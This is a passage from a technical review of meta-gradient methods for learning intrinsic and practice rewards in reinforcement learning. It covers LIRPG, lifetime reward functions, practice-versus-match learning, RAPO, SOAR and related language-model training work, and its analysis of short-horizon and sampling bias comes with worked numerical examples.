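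A lifetime is a fixed number of episodes in which one agent learns one task. At the start, the algorithm draws a task at random and gives the agent a new random policy, which then trains on the learned reward alone. When the lifetime ends, the algorithm discards the policy but keeps the reward function. The measured score is the lifetime return, averaged over tasks $\mathcal{T}$ and initial policies $\theta_0$:

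$$J(\eta)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0,\mathcal{T}}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,r^{ex}_{t+1}\Big]$$

$T$ is the number of steps in the whole lifetime, so the sum runs across episode boundaries. This is the optimal reward problem of Singh and colleagues, with lifetime task reward as the fitness $F$ and gradients in place of exhaustive search.

The reward function is a recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step. It receives the agent's full history over its lifetime so far, including past task rewards, whereas the policy receives only the current state. The reward function can therefore adjust its rewards based on what the agent has already tried.

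A lifetime can contain thousands of policy updates, too many to differentiate through, so the researchers cut off the derivative after five. In one of their environments, the agent updates its policy every four steps, and five updates cover only 20 steps. To take account of what happens later, they trained a lifetime value function $V_\phi$, which predicts the remaining lifetime return from the history $\tau$. The score then combines $n$ steps of actual task rewards with a prediction of the rest:

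$$G_t\approx\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r^{ex}_{t+k+1}+\gamma^n V_\phi(\tau_{t+n})$$

If the agent discovers something useful, the predicted return rises even if the discovery earned nothing. The outer update can then favour rewards that led to the discovery. But part of the score is now a prediction, which may be wrong.

The Random ABC environment shows why this matters. A small room contains three objects, and touching one ends the episode. For each lifetime of 50 episodes, the algorithm draws A's value from between −1 and 1, B's from between −0.5 and 0, and C's from between 0 and 0.5. On average, A is worth 0 and C is worth 0.25, so an agent that maximizes only the current episode's return should always choose C, for an expected total of 12.5. If it instead tries A and C once each and then sticks with the better one, it can expect about 0.396 per episode for the remaining 48 episodes and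 about 19.25 in total. (These sums ignore discounting, which reduces the advantage without removing it.) The first visit to A yields 0.25 less than C on average, and a score based on the episode return would count only that loss.

The learned reward produced almost exactly this strategy. In one example, A was worth 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit A in the first episode and C in the second, then favoured A from the third onwards. It discouraged visits to B throughout.

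Zheng and colleagues tested the method in four small grid worlds and evaluated each learned reward on new agents with 30 random seeds:

| Environment | Episodes per lifetime | Task | Behaviour under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | 200 | Find a hidden goal that stays in one place for the lifetime | Searches unvisited places, then stops exploring once it finds the goal |
| Random ABC | 50 | Find the best of three objects | Tries A and C, then returns to the better one |
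| Key-Box | 5,000 | Fetch a key, then open the best of three boxes | Learns to fetch the key and explores the boxes near-optimally |
| Non-stationary ABC | 1,000 | Choose among objects when A and C swap values every 250 episodes | Becomes less committed to the best object shortly before the swap |

In Key-Box, agents that trained on the task reward never learned to open a box. In Non-stationary ABC, the learned reward turned negative a few episodes before the swap, which made the policy more random and let the agent adapt quickly afterwards. Replacing the lifetime return with the episode return hurt performance in every environment except Empty Rooms. Limiting the reward function's input to the current step also hurt performance.

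These results measure how quickly a new agent learns once the reward function exists, and exclude the training needed to produce it. That training took 200,000 updates of $\eta$, each averaged over 64 parallel lifetimes. The comparison agents, which learned from the task reward with or without a standard exploration bonus, had no such prior experience of the environments.

### What transferred to new agents

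A fairer comparison is with methods that also learn from many earlier tasks but store the result in a policy. Zheng and colleagues tried MAML, which learns a good starting policy, and RL², which trains a recurrent policy to use information from earlier episodes. RL² did better than the learned reward when the agent stayed the same. Its policy could already move around, while the other agents had to learn this from scratch in every lifetime. The learned reward eventually reached a similar level to RL² and outperformed MAML.

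The ranking changed when the researchers reversed the controls in Random ABC, swapping left with right and up with down. RL² and MAML did poorly because their policies relied on the old controls. New agents could still learn from the learned reward, which depended on how the agent's state changed and not on which action caused the change. These agents started with random policies, so they had no old behavior to unlearn. The reward also worked for agents with four additional diagonal moves, and for agents that used Q-learning, even though the reward had been trained with a different learning algorithm.

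Zheng and colleagues describe this as the difference between knowing what to do and knowing how to do it. LIRPG's original Atari network would probably have transferred less well, because it gave each action a separate reward, and reversing the controls would have attached those rewards to the wrong movements. The tests were also limited, because only the agents changed while the rooms, objects and range of possible values stayed as they were in training.

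### One-step meta-gradients in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has kept the derivative through a single update and applied it to other training signals. The closest descendant of LIRPG is *iGC* (Nguyen, Alberstein and colleagues, 2026), which trains a policy to improve an antibody one mutation at a time. The task reward is the laboratory-measured effect of each mutation on binding to a target. When trained directly on this reward, the policy either repeated a few highly rewarded mutations or concentrated on parts of the antibody where mutations do little harm.

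They replaced it with the difference between the outputs of two learned networks, one that smooths the measured rewards and one that imposes a "tax" on sequences that are common or easy to reach. Both networks learn from their effect on a trial policy update, and the actual policy trains on the resulting reward. When limited to two to four mutations, the system rediscovered 110 of 799 beneficial sequences from antibody family trees that it had not seen in training. This figure doesn't isolate the value of the learned reward, because the policy also started from a model of natural mutations and was penalized for straying from it.

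In language models, the tuned quantity is often a weight. *AMFT* tunes the balance between imitation and reinforcement learning, using both a meta-gradient and a simpler rule to adjust the weight. It reports an average of 61.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.0% using only the rule and 55.0% using only the meta-gradient.

*MetaOPD* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tunes how much each token, a short piece of text produced by a language model, counts in training. A small "student" model writes solutions to mathematics problems, and a larger "teacher" model gives feedback on every token. A separate network sets the weight of each token's feedback. The algorithm makes a trial update to the student, measures the updated student's loss on a set of reference solutions, and adjusts the weighting network to reduce that loss. Unlike LIRPG, it then discards the trial update and redoes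 it with the new token weights.

Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 15.97% with equal weights to 17.96% for a student with 0.6 billion parameters, and from 25.07% to 27.32% for one with 1.7 billion. The best fixed weighting rule reached 17.07% and 26.19%, respectively. Wang and colleagues call the outer loss a validation loss, but its reference solutions come from the same training set as the student's problems, and the two can overlap. The final benchmarks were separate from that training set.

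They also tested whether the reference solutions would have helped more as ordinary training material. Using the loss on those solutions to judge updates had improved average accuracy, but adding it directly to the larger student's training lowered average accuracy at all three strengths they tried. The student did, however, solve more problems at least once in eight attempts.

### Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization

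In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed set of recorded experience, so it can't test an updated policy by playing an episode. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Choi and Hong, 2026) still uses a one-step meta-gradient in this setting. Its method, RAPO, tunes how closely the policy has to follow the recorded actions and doesn't change the rewards.

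One of the two algorithms they build on is TD3+BC, which trains a policy to choose actions for which a learned critic predicts high returns, and penalizes it for departing from the actions in the dataset. A coefficient $\alpha$ sets the balance between these two terms. If $\alpha$ is too low, the policy merely copies the data, and if it is too high, the policy relies on the critic's predictions about actions that the data hardly cover.

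The policy in TD3+BC has two jobs. It selects the agent's actions, and it also supplies the actions from which the critic calculates its own training targets. RAPO gives these jobs to separate policies with separate coefficients. It makes a trial update on one minibatch, which is a small random sample of the data, and scores the updated policy on another. For the policy that selects the agent's actions, the score in each state is

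$$\hat B=g_0\cdot\delta a-\tfrac12\,\lVert g_+-g_0\rVert\,\lVert\delta a\rVert$$

where $\delta a$ is the change in the chosen action, and $g_0$ and $g_+$ are the slopes of the critic's prediction before and after the change. The first term estimates the improvement. The second subtracts a penalty if the slope has changed, because a straight-line estimate is then less reliable. The other policy's score penalises updates that shift the critic's targets.

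The separate minibatch avoids the shared sampling noise that Xu and colleagues criticised in LIRPG, but it isn't fully independent because the critic that provides the score has trained on the same dataset. The score also contains no new task rewards, and Cho and colleagues note that it can't guarantee an improvement in the actual return.

The second base algorithm, IQL, trains its critic without using the policy, so RAPO tunes only one coefficient, which controls how strongly the policy favours the better recorded actions. The experiments used 15 tasks from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark. In nine of them simulated robots learn to move, and in the other six a four-legged robot has to cross a maze. Each normalised score is an average over four training runs.

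| | Movement | Mazes | All 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 80.8 | 31.7 | 61.2 |
| TD3+BC with RAPO | 91.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 |
| IQL | 78.6 | 55.4 | 69.3 |
| IQL with RAPO | 81.2 | 62.1 | 73.5 |

The largest gains came in the mazes. On the two largest, TD3+BC scored zero, while the version with RAPO scored 48 and 51.

As with LIRPG's Atari results, part of the gain comes from tuning. The coefficients have their own learning rate, which Cho and colleagues chose for each task from three values, using the same scores they report. On one of the Hopper tasks, the three rates gave scores of 111.0, 79.1 and 45.4. With the lowest rate on every task, TD3+BC with RAPO averages about 78.1 instead of 83.0. That is still far above plain TD3+BC, but only slightly above the best competing methods, which averaged 77.6.

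The average fell from 83.0 to 78.8 when Cho and colleagues scored updates by the critic's predicted improvement without the penalty for a changing slope. The score with the penalty may well be better, but the comparison favours it because both versions used the learning rates that had worked best with it.

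## Learning what to reward during practice

In LIRPG, the task reward is available throughout training because every episode that trains the policy also measures its performance. An agent that practises between matches has to train for long periods without the task reward. Rajendran and colleagues extended LIRPG to this setting by learning a separate reward for practice, tuned according to how practice affects later matches. The practice environment can also differ from the match environment. For example, the agent might practise against a wall but play matches against an opponent.

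### One cycle of match and practice

Each cycle begins with a match. The agent plays with its current policy $\pi_\theta$ and makes an ordinary policy-gradient update on the task reward, which changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. The agent then practises with the new policy $\pi_{\theta'}$. It receives no task reward, so the return $G^{in}_t$ consists entirely of learned rewards $r_\eta$:

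$$\theta''=\theta'+\alpha_p\sum_t G^{in}_t\,\nabla_{\theta'}\log\pi_{\theta'}(a^p_t\mid s^p_t)$$

The superscript $p$ marks states and actions from practice. The algorithm then uses LIRPG's chain rule to estimate how a change in the practice reward would have altered the match performance of $\pi_{\theta''}$, and uses this estimate to adjust $\eta$. The derivative passes only through the practice update, which now reinforces actions taken in practice even though the agent is scored on matches. For example, returning a ball off a wall receives a higher practice reward if the resulting change in $\theta$ makes the agent better against an opponent.

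The agent's input includes a flag indicating whether it is in practice or in a match. Without the flag, the policy would have to behave the same way in both whenever the situations looked alike, even if good practice required behavior that would lose a match. The flag also helps the network that predicts returns, since the same situation can have different returns in practice and in a match.

Practice can improve match performance only through parameters that affect both settings. Suppose the agent chooses between left and right, and goes right with probability $1/(1+e^{-(w+p)})$ in practice and $1/(1+e^{-(w+m)})$ in a match. Both settings share $w$, while $p$ affects only practice and $m$ affects only matches. All three start at zero. If the agent goes right in practice and receives a learned return of 1, a step size of 0.1 raises $w$ and $p$ by 0.05 each. The probability of going right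 rises from 0.5 to 0.525 in practice and to 0.512 in a match. Without a shared parameter, practice would not change the match policy, and the meta-gradient for the practice reward would be zero. The networks that Rajendran and colleagues used for video games share all the image-processing layers between practice and matches, and the flag only adds a learned vector to the activations near the output.

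### Scoring on the next match or an earlier one

Estimating the gradient of the match score at $\theta''$ requires match experience. The algorithm can wait for the next match, which the agent plays with $\pi_{\theta''}$ anyway. The estimate is then an ordinary policy gradient and needs no correction, but the practice reward can't change until that match is over.

The other option is to reuse the previous match. The agent played it with $\pi_\theta$, before both the match update and the practice update, so the estimate needs LIRPG's importance-sampling correction, with $\pi_{\theta''}$ as the new policy and $\pi_\theta$ as the old one. (The formula for this in *How Should an Agent Practice?* has logarithms in the numerator and denominator, apparently a misprint of the one that Zheng and colleagues give.)

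In a small grid world, where the agent learned from whole episodes, Rajendran and colleagues scored each practice update on the next match. In the video games they used A2C, which updates the policy many times within an episode, so waiting for a match after each update was impractical. Instead, they stored past match steps, 12,000 for Pong and 4,000 for PacMan, and scored each practice update on a batch of 1,000. A PacMan match lasted at most 200 steps, so a full store covered at least 20 matches, some played by considerably older policies. Reusing stored matches also risks fitting the practice reward to those particular matches.

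### The best practice reward changes as the agent learns

The grid world is a corridor of eight cells, with trash at the left end and a bin at the right. The agent starts at the left end with a load of trash, and in a match it earns a reward of 1 for each load it brings to the bin. It drops the load automatically and picks up another if it returns to the left end. Before each match, the agent has three practice episodes in the same corridor without the task reward. Every episode lasts 45 to 50 steps, enough for at least three deliveries.

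The agent soon learned to deliver one load per match, and after about 100 matches it began to deliver two. To see what a good practice reward looked like at different stages, Rajendran and colleagues froze the policy after match 1 and again after match 200. Each time, they kept updating the reward parameters, using extra practice and matches, until the reward stopped changing. The final reward approximates the best one for an agent at that skill level to practice with.

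For the beginner, the reward tended to be higher closer to the bin, whether or not the agent was carrying trash. This encourages the agent to practise walking right, which is all it needs for its first delivery. After 200 matches, the agent could reliably deliver one load, and the reward was highest when it was at the left end without trash. To reach that state, the agent has to take its load to the bin and come back. It then picks up a new load automatically, so it has to repeat the trip to earn the highest reward again.

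Neither reward would suit the other agent. An agent maximizes the first by walking to the bin and staying there, so an experienced agent trained on it would not learn to return. Under the second, a beginner would have to cross the corridor twice to reach the state with the highest reward, which it would rarely do by chance. The learned reward therefore has to change as the policy changes. The lifetime reward functions of Zheng and colleagues also adapt to the learner, but they take its history as input, so their parameters can stay fixed.

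The corridor experiment illustrates this dependence but doesn't measure the value of practice, since it had no comparison agent that learned only from matches.

The same dependence appears when language models are trained on mathematics. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) prove in *LILO* that, under most existing reinforcement learning methods, a model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong or always gets right. These methods typically compare several attempts at the same question, so they provide no learning signal when every attempt earns the same reward. A question that is useful for training one model can therefore be useless for a weaker or stronger one.

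*OpenSIR* (2025) tested what happens when practice problems stop adapting to the student. In this system, a language model acts both as a teacher that writes mathematics problems and as a student that solves them, with a target solve rate of about 70%. When the researchers trained only the student and left the teacher in its initial state, the solve rate fell from 72.2% to 64.6%, and the student performed worse at the end.

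### Pong against a wall and PacMan without ghosts

Rajendran and colleagues ran their main experiments on versions of two Atari games in which practice differs from matches. In Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and scores a point when the computer opponent misses. After every match, it practised for 3,000 steps against a wall instead of the opponent. Practice can teach the agent to follow the ball and return it, but the wall always reflects the ball at the angle at which it arrived, while an opponent's paddle can change the ball's angle and speed. The agent also can't practise aiming away from an opponent, as a good player does.

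In PacMan, the agent eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After every match, it practised in the same maze without ghosts for three 100-step episodes. It could learn the layout of the maze and efficient routes to the pellets, but not how to change its route when a ghost was in the way.

The researchers compared four conditions, each with ten random seeds. One agent learned only from matches. The second also practised using the learned reward. The third practised using a reward network with fixed random parameters, to test whether updating the reward matters or any practice is enough. For the fourth, a network learned during matches to predict the task reward, and its predictions served as the practice reward. This is a natural alternative because it rewards the agent for things that would probably have scored in a match.

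Rajendran and colleagues also compared practicing with the learned reward to replacing practice with extra matches, keeping the total number of steps the same. The table shows how the agent with the learned practice reward performed compared with each alternative.

| Alternative | Pong | PacMan |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of matches, no practice | Learned faster | Learned faster |
| Practice with a fixed random reward | Much better | Much better |
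| Practice with a predicted match reward | Better | Much slower at first, slightly better in the end |
| Extra matches instead of practice | Learned faster and played better | Worse |

The first two rows support the method in both games. Practice helped, and the poor results with a random reward show that the benefit came from updating the reward and not just from time in the practice environment. But a random reward is a weak baseline. The experiments did not include a hand-designed reward, such as a point for every ball returned, which a designer would probably try first.

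The predicted reward is a stronger baseline. In PacMan, eating pellets helps in both practice and matches, so a network that had learned to predict points could give useful practice rewards early on. The meta-gradient method took longer because it had to learn the value of pellets from their effect on match performance. Rajendran and colleagues suggest that the learned reward eventually did better because it can change as the agent improves and because it accounts for how practice changes the policy's behaviour in matches. They did not test this explanation separately.

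In Pong, the match reward fits practice less well. The wall returns every ball, so in practice the agent can miss the ball but can't win a point. This may be why the predicted reward did worse there.

The last row shows that the Pong agent learned faster by spending part of its time practicing against a wall than by playing matches throughout, which surprised Rajendran and colleagues. They hypothesize that returning the ball is easier to learn against a wall. In PacMan, good play depends heavily on the ghosts, and practice without them could not replace matches. Practice also left less time for matches, since a match lasted at most 200 steps and the practice after it lasted 300. An agent that spent all its time in matches could play at least two and a half times as many.

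The relevant comparison depends on what limits the number of matches. An office robot's next working day starts at the same time whether or not the robot practices in the evening, so it loses little by practicing then, and the comparison that matters is the one with the same number of matches. In a simulator that can start a new match at any time, practice should be compared with playing extra matches.

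The tuning slightly favoured the learned reward. All the agents used A2C's default policy settings, but the researchers also tuned the sizes of the store and the batches of match steps, which are used only to learn the practice reward.

### How different practice can be

Rajendran and colleagues did not know how different practice and matches could be before the method stopped working. They had tried only two games in which the practice and match environments differed, and they left open which environments are suitable for practice and whether an algorithm could construct them. They also expected very sparse or delayed match rewards to remain difficult, because the method has no other information about what to reward during practice.

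*The Indoor-Training Effect* (2024) provides some evidence that the Pong result extends to other games. The study added noise to the way an environment responds to actions and found that agents trained without the noise could do better in the noisy environment than agents trained in it. The same effect appeared across 60 variations of PacMan, Pong and Breakout, including changes to the behaviour of PacMan's ghosts and Pong's paddles. This shows that an environment can be good for learning even if it differs from the one agents are tested in, though not that the same holds when the practice reward also has to be learned.

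An agent can also misjudge which changes are improvements when practice differs from evaluation. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) studied language-model agents that write down lessons from experience and consult them in later tasks. Its method, RBC, used practice tasks to choose which lessons to keep. Where practice and evaluation tasks were alike, the rankings of the seven candidates in each setting were similar on both, with a median rank correlation of 0.89. The choice was less reliable on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, where the practice tasks came from a different part of the benchmark. Choosing lessons on held-out tasks from the evaluation part improved success by a further 2.2 percentage points with one lesson-writing system and 0.4 with another.

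### Learning from practice without a meta-gradient

Some later methods still judge practice by later performance but don't differentiate through the policy update. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) treats the reward function as a second agent whose actions are the rewards it gives. PPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, trains this second agent to choose rewards that lead to good task performance. The first agent's learning process is part of the second agent's environment.

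This avoids calculating how the rewards change the policy's parameters, and it works even if the effect of the rewards on behaviour has no derivative. But the second agent has to learn by trial and error what a meta-gradient would calculate from the known form of the policy update, so its training signal can be noisier. Each update of the reward function used data from 30 complete training runs of the first agent.

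Pappalardo and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot-arm tasks such as closing a door or pressing a button. New agents trained for only 4,000 steps. With the learned reward, they succeeded more often than agents trained on detailed hand-designed rewards, even though the reward function received only a sparse signal of success. But the reward function had already been trained on other variations of each task, with the hand-designed rewards providing the score, so the method still needs an informative score at some stage.

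The closest later counterpart in language models is SOAR, which Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, designed for problems that are too hard for direct training. They selected competition mathematics problems that a model with three billion parameters had failed to solve in 128 attempts. One copy of the model, the teacher, writes 64 practice problems with answers, without seeing the hard problems. Another copy, the student, trains on them for ten updates and then attempts a sample of the hard problems. The teacher's reward is the resulting change in the student's accuracy:

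$$R=\text{accuracy after practice}-\text{accuracy before practice}$$

The teacher learns from this reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. The student normally returns to its starting point after each trial, so that different sets of practice problems can be compared fairly. When the teacher's average reward over the last three rounds exceeds one percentage point, the best student becomes the new starting point, and the teacher then has to improve on that student. In one run, the practice problems changed from word problems and basic formulas to shorter problems in algebra and calculus as the student advanced.

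After direct training on the hard problems, the student solved 9.6% of held-out problems from the MATH benchmark at least once in 32 attempts. Adding the teacher's practice problems raised this share by 9.3 percentage points. Direct training with four times as many attempts per problem raised it by only 2.8 points, so extra computing time alone does not explain the gain. On HARP, a second set of competition problems, the gain from practice was 4.2 points.

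Sundaram and colleagues also trained teachers to write problems of moderate difficulty, without measuring whether those problems helped students with the hard ones. Their students did worse on average, and one of the three teachers produced problems from which students learned little or nothing. By one measure of diversity, 128 problems from these teachers contained about 11 distinct concepts, compared with 32 to 35 for teachers rewarded for their student's progress. Correct answers mattered less than one might expect, since only about a third of the practice problems that led to a new starting point had fully correct solutions.

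SOAR still works only if the student can solve some of the hard problems after practice, since otherwise every set of practice problems gets the same reward. It also takes a lot of compute, because each reward for the teacher requires training several students.

### Deciding what to practise

Other methods keep the reward for each task fixed and choose which task the agent should practise next. *What to Practice Next?* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) does this for language-model agents that turn their experience into reusable notes. The method estimates the agent's level in several skills from a record of successes and failures. It then selects tasks that are predicted to raise these estimates, giving more weight to weak skills, and sometimes selects tasks whose effects are uncertain.

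They tested the method on simulated household tasks and online shopping, using three ways of turning experience into notes. In all six combinations, it achieved a higher average success rate on held-out tasks than choosing practice tasks uniformly at random, by 1.5 to 13.2 percentage points on the household tasks and 0.9 to 3.1 on shopping. But it maximises the change in its own estimate of the agent's skills, which may not match the actual change.

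Robots face a similar choice when they have only a few free hours. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2024) has a robot estimate how reliable each of its skills is, predict how much practice would improve each one, and calculate how that would affect the robot's success on future tasks. The robot then practises the skill with the highest expected benefit. A real robot improved at two long tasks after practising on its own for a few hours.

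Vats, Harithas and colleagues (2026) show in *Deliberate Practice* how this approach can go wrong if it accounts only for the next round of practice. In their example, a robot can earn a reward of 1 by using a single skill, or a reward of 4 by using two other skills in succession. Each skill initially works 10% of the time, and every practice episode adds 10 percentage points. The expected reward is 0.1 for the first plan and $0.1\times0.1\times4=0.04$ for the second. One episode of practice on the single skill raises the first to 0.2, while one episode on either of the other skills raises the second only to 0.08. A robot that looks one episode ahead therefore practises the single skill and ends up with a reward of 1. With 20 episodes, it could have mastered both of the other skills in 18 and earned 4. A meta-gradient through one policy update has a similarly short horizon.

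Their own method plans all the practice in advance. It predicts how reliable each skill would become after a given amount of practice, then finds the combination of practice and task plan with the highest expected reward. In a simulated task, a robot could put an object in one of three drawers. The drawers earned rewards of 1, 2 and 4, and those with higher rewards required more difficult plans. With 100 practice episodes, the method prepared for the easiest drawer. With 150 it chose the middle one, and with 250 the most valuable. The competing methods practised for the easiest drawer however many episodes they had.

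A real robot showed the same pattern when making breakfast. With 30 episodes of practice it learned to start a toaster, for a reward of 1, and with 60 it learned to open and close a microwave and earned 2 for hot oatmeal. So the best skill to practise depends on both what the learner can already do and how much time it has left. The method relies on predicting how fast each skill will improve, and Vats and colleagues warn that if these predictions are too optimistic, the robot may use all its episodes on a plan it can't learn in time.

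## Bias and noise in the one-step derivative

The robot in the example from Vats and colleagues ended up with the smaller reward because it looked only one practice episode ahead. Similarly, a one-step meta-gradient measures the effect of only one policy update, so tuning with it can rule out a training reward whose benefits take longer to appear. This can happen with exploration rewards, for example, because exploring lowers performance at first and improves it only once the agent has learned from what it found.

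### A bonus that helps only later

Suppose an agent can leave at once with a certain reward of 0.8, or enter a room with two levers, one of which pays 1 and the other nothing. It enters with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-u})$, and once inside it pulls the good lever with probability $q=1/(1+e^{-v})$. Both parameters start at zero, so entering the room is worth 0.5 on average. The policy trains on the task reward plus a bonus $\eta$ for entering. With exact averages and a step size of 2, each inner update is

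$$u\leftarrow u+2\,p(1-p)\,(q+\eta-0.8),\qquad v\leftarrow v+2\,p\,q(1-q)$$

The second update contains a factor of $p$ because the agent learns about the levers only when it enters the room. The score includes only task reward.

| Updates | Score with no bonus | Score with a bonus of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 0.690 | 0.675 |
| 4 | 0.762 | 0.759 |
| 5 | 0.776 | 0.788 |
| 10 | 0.815 | 0.890 |

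The bonus lowers the score for the first four updates and raises it from the fifth onward. At $\eta=0$, the one-step meta-gradient is about −0.03, so the outer update would turn the bonus into a penalty. This figure has no sampling error and is the correct derivative of the score after one update, but it is a poor guide to the score after ten.

The derivative leaves out two effects. After one update the agent still pulls the wrong lever almost half the time, so the room is not yet worth entering. The bonus also changes the data that later updates learn from. More visits mean more lever pulls, which make $v$ rise faster. The bonus has no effect on $v$ in the first update, because the old policy made the visits that update learns from.

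Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) named this kind of error short-horizon bias in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. They tuned the learning rate, which is the step size, and momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, on a test problem with 1,000 parameters, a bowl-shaped loss and noisy gradients. Choosing both settings at every step to minimise the loss one step later gave a final loss of 63.86. The best fixed settings gave 42.19, and a schedule tuned for the loss after 250 steps gave 4.25.

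The loss surface was a bowl, steep in some directions and shallow in others. Noise kept the parameters bouncing in the steep directions, and lowering the learning rate reduced the loss immediately by damping the bouncing. But progress in the shallow directions required a high learning rate for a long time. The long-horizon schedule kept the rate high for about 50 steps before lowering it, while the one-step schedule lowered it almost at once. Without noise, the one-step schedule was as good as the long-horizon one.

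The effect was also large in a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, the training loss with a schedule tuned for 100 steps was more than a thousand times the loss with a schedule tuned for 20,000, although the difference in classification errors was less drastic.

Wu and colleagues did not test learned rewards, but the same problem could arise with them. If a policy trains only on a learned reward, doubling that reward everywhere doubles the policy update, so the scale of the reward acts as a learning rate. A one-step meta-gradient may shrink the rewards only because this reduces noise in the next update.

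Ignoring the noise does not solve the problem. When Wu and colleagues used the same batch of data for every lookahead step, the learning rates became so high that training was unstable. LIRPG does something similar when it uses one episode both to update the policy and to score the update.

### Looking several updates ahead

The direct way to reduce the bias is to differentiate through more updates, but this makes the estimate noisier. *One Step at a Time* (Bonnet, Caron and colleagues, 2021) measured both effects on the game Snake. The agent steers a snake around a 12-by-12 grid and earns a reward of 1 for each fruit, up to 143. The snake grows with every fruit, and the episode ends if it hits itself or leaves the grid, so good play requires planning.

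Meta-gradients tuned four settings of the A2C algorithm: the discount factor, the bootstrapping parameter and the weights on two parts of the training loss. To look $n$ updates ahead, the tuning method made $n$ trial updates, each with new experience, and differentiated the final score through all of them. It then kept the first update and discarded the rest, so the agent's own updates used the same amount of data for any $n$, but the tuning used more data as $n$ grew.

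| Updates ahead | Final return (standard deviation across seeds) | Standard deviation of the meta-gradient, relative to one step |
|---|---|---|
| None, fixed settings | 67 (3) | – |
| 1 | 85 (28) | 1.0 |
| 3 | 114 (15) | 4.6 |
| 5 | 97 (7) | 8.6 |
| 10 | 86 (9) | 23.5 |
| Mixture of 1 to 3 | 115 (2) | 1.7 |
| Mixture of 1 to 5 | 113 (12) | 2.6 |

Looking three updates ahead gave a better return than looking one ahead, but looking ten ahead did not. To check that noise was responsible, Bonnet and colleagues used the ten-state chain on which Xu and colleagues had tuned discount factors. On the chain it was practical to average 256 meta-gradients for every outer update, which removed most of the noise. With averaging, looking five or ten updates ahead did better than looking one ahead.

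The returns on Snake come from only three seeds, and the 29-point difference between one step and three is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could easily be luck. The growth in noise is much better established, because the researchers measured it with batches of 96 meta-gradients at 300 points during training. The fixed settings were a weak baseline, since a higher discount factor would have improved them.

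The formula for several updates suggests why the noise grows so fast. If $J^{in}$ is the return that the policy trains on and $\theta_n$ the policy after $n$ updates,

$$\frac{d\theta_n}{d\eta}=\alpha\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\Big[\prod_{j=i+1}^{n-1}\big(I+\alpha\nabla^2_\theta J^{in}(\theta_j)\big)\Big]\nabla_\eta\nabla_\theta J^{in}(\theta_i)$$

With $n=1$ the product is empty, so the formula contains no Hessian. With $n=10$, the effect of the first update is multiplied by nine Hessian factors. If each one stretches the same direction by 30%, together they stretch it, and any noise in it, more than tenfold. Bonnet and colleagues consider these products the likely cause of the growing variance, but they did not prove it.

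Learned optimisers, which are networks that compute the parameter updates for another network, have a related problem. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) describes how errors in early updates carry over to later ones, so training is more likely to diverge late in a run. The paper treats the very large meta-gradients that result as noise, because they can distort the outer updates long after the loss has recovered.

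Bonnet and colleagues' remedy is to mix the horizons. If $g_i$ is the meta-gradient from looking $i$ updates ahead, the outer update uses

$$\frac{1-\kappa}{1-\kappa^n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\kappa^{i-1}g_i,\qquad \kappa=1-\frac1n$$

For $n=3$, the weights on the one-, two- and three-step derivatives are about 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21, so nearly half the estimate comes from the least noisy derivative and the rest adds some information about later effects. On Snake, the three-step mixture matched the return of the plain three-step derivative, and its standard deviation was little more than a third as large. Three seeds are too few to show that the mixture was better, but it reduced the noise without obviously lowering the return.

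### Sampling errors in the inner update

Even with a fixed horizon, a meta-gradient can be wrong on average because the agent estimates its policy updates from samples. Liu and colleagues identify two sources of bias. The first, which they call compositional bias, comes from estimating the score's gradient at an updated policy that is itself an estimate. Sampling error makes this policy differ from the one an exact update would produce. Even if the sampled policy is right on average, the average of the gradients generally differs from the gradient at the average policy.

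For example, suppose an agent goes right with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, starting at $\theta=0$. Going right earns 1 in both the learned reward and the measured score, and going left earns nothing. With a step size of 2, the exact inner update moves $\theta$ to 0.5, where the slope of the score is 0.2350. An update from one sampled episode moves $\theta$ to 1 if the agent went right and leaves it at 0 if it went left. The average slope at those two points is 0.2233, 0.0117 too low. If the agent averages four episodes before updating, the error falls to 0.0030.

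Liu and colleagues prove an upper limit on this bias that, for one update, is proportional to the step size and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes. The error in the example falls faster, to about a quarter with four times the data. In *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Beikmohammadi, Khirirat and Magnússon (2026) prove that under stronger smoothness assumptions the limit is inversely proportional to the number of episodes. Their method learns a starting policy for many agents to share, not a reward, but it uses the same kind of nested estimate.

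The second source of bias is the Hessian, which enters the derivative of a learned reward from the second update onwards. Programs usually calculate it by automatic differentiation, which treats the sampled actions as fixed data and so omits the effect of $\theta$ on which actions the agent takes.

In the left-or-right example, the average return equals the probability of going right, whose second derivative at $\theta=0$ is zero. Automatic differentiation of the usual policy-gradient formula gives −0.125 on average, because it omits the effect of $\theta$ on how often the agent goes right, which contributes +0.125.

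To measure the effect on LIRPG, Liu and colleagues used small random decision problems whose exact meta-gradient they could calculate. They compared plain automatic differentiation with a method that corrects most of the Hessian's bias. With one inner update, the two methods' estimates agreed equally well with the exact meta-gradient. By five updates, the correlation was low for plain automatic differentiation but still relatively high for the corrected method. In Atari games, the correction also substantially improved an agent that tuned its discount factor by looking three updates ahead.

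### The missing sampling correction

Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, reach the opposite conclusion about the Hessian, that adding a term from the exact, averaged update introduces bias. A real agent makes sampled updates, and automatic differentiation gives the correct derivative of a sampled update.

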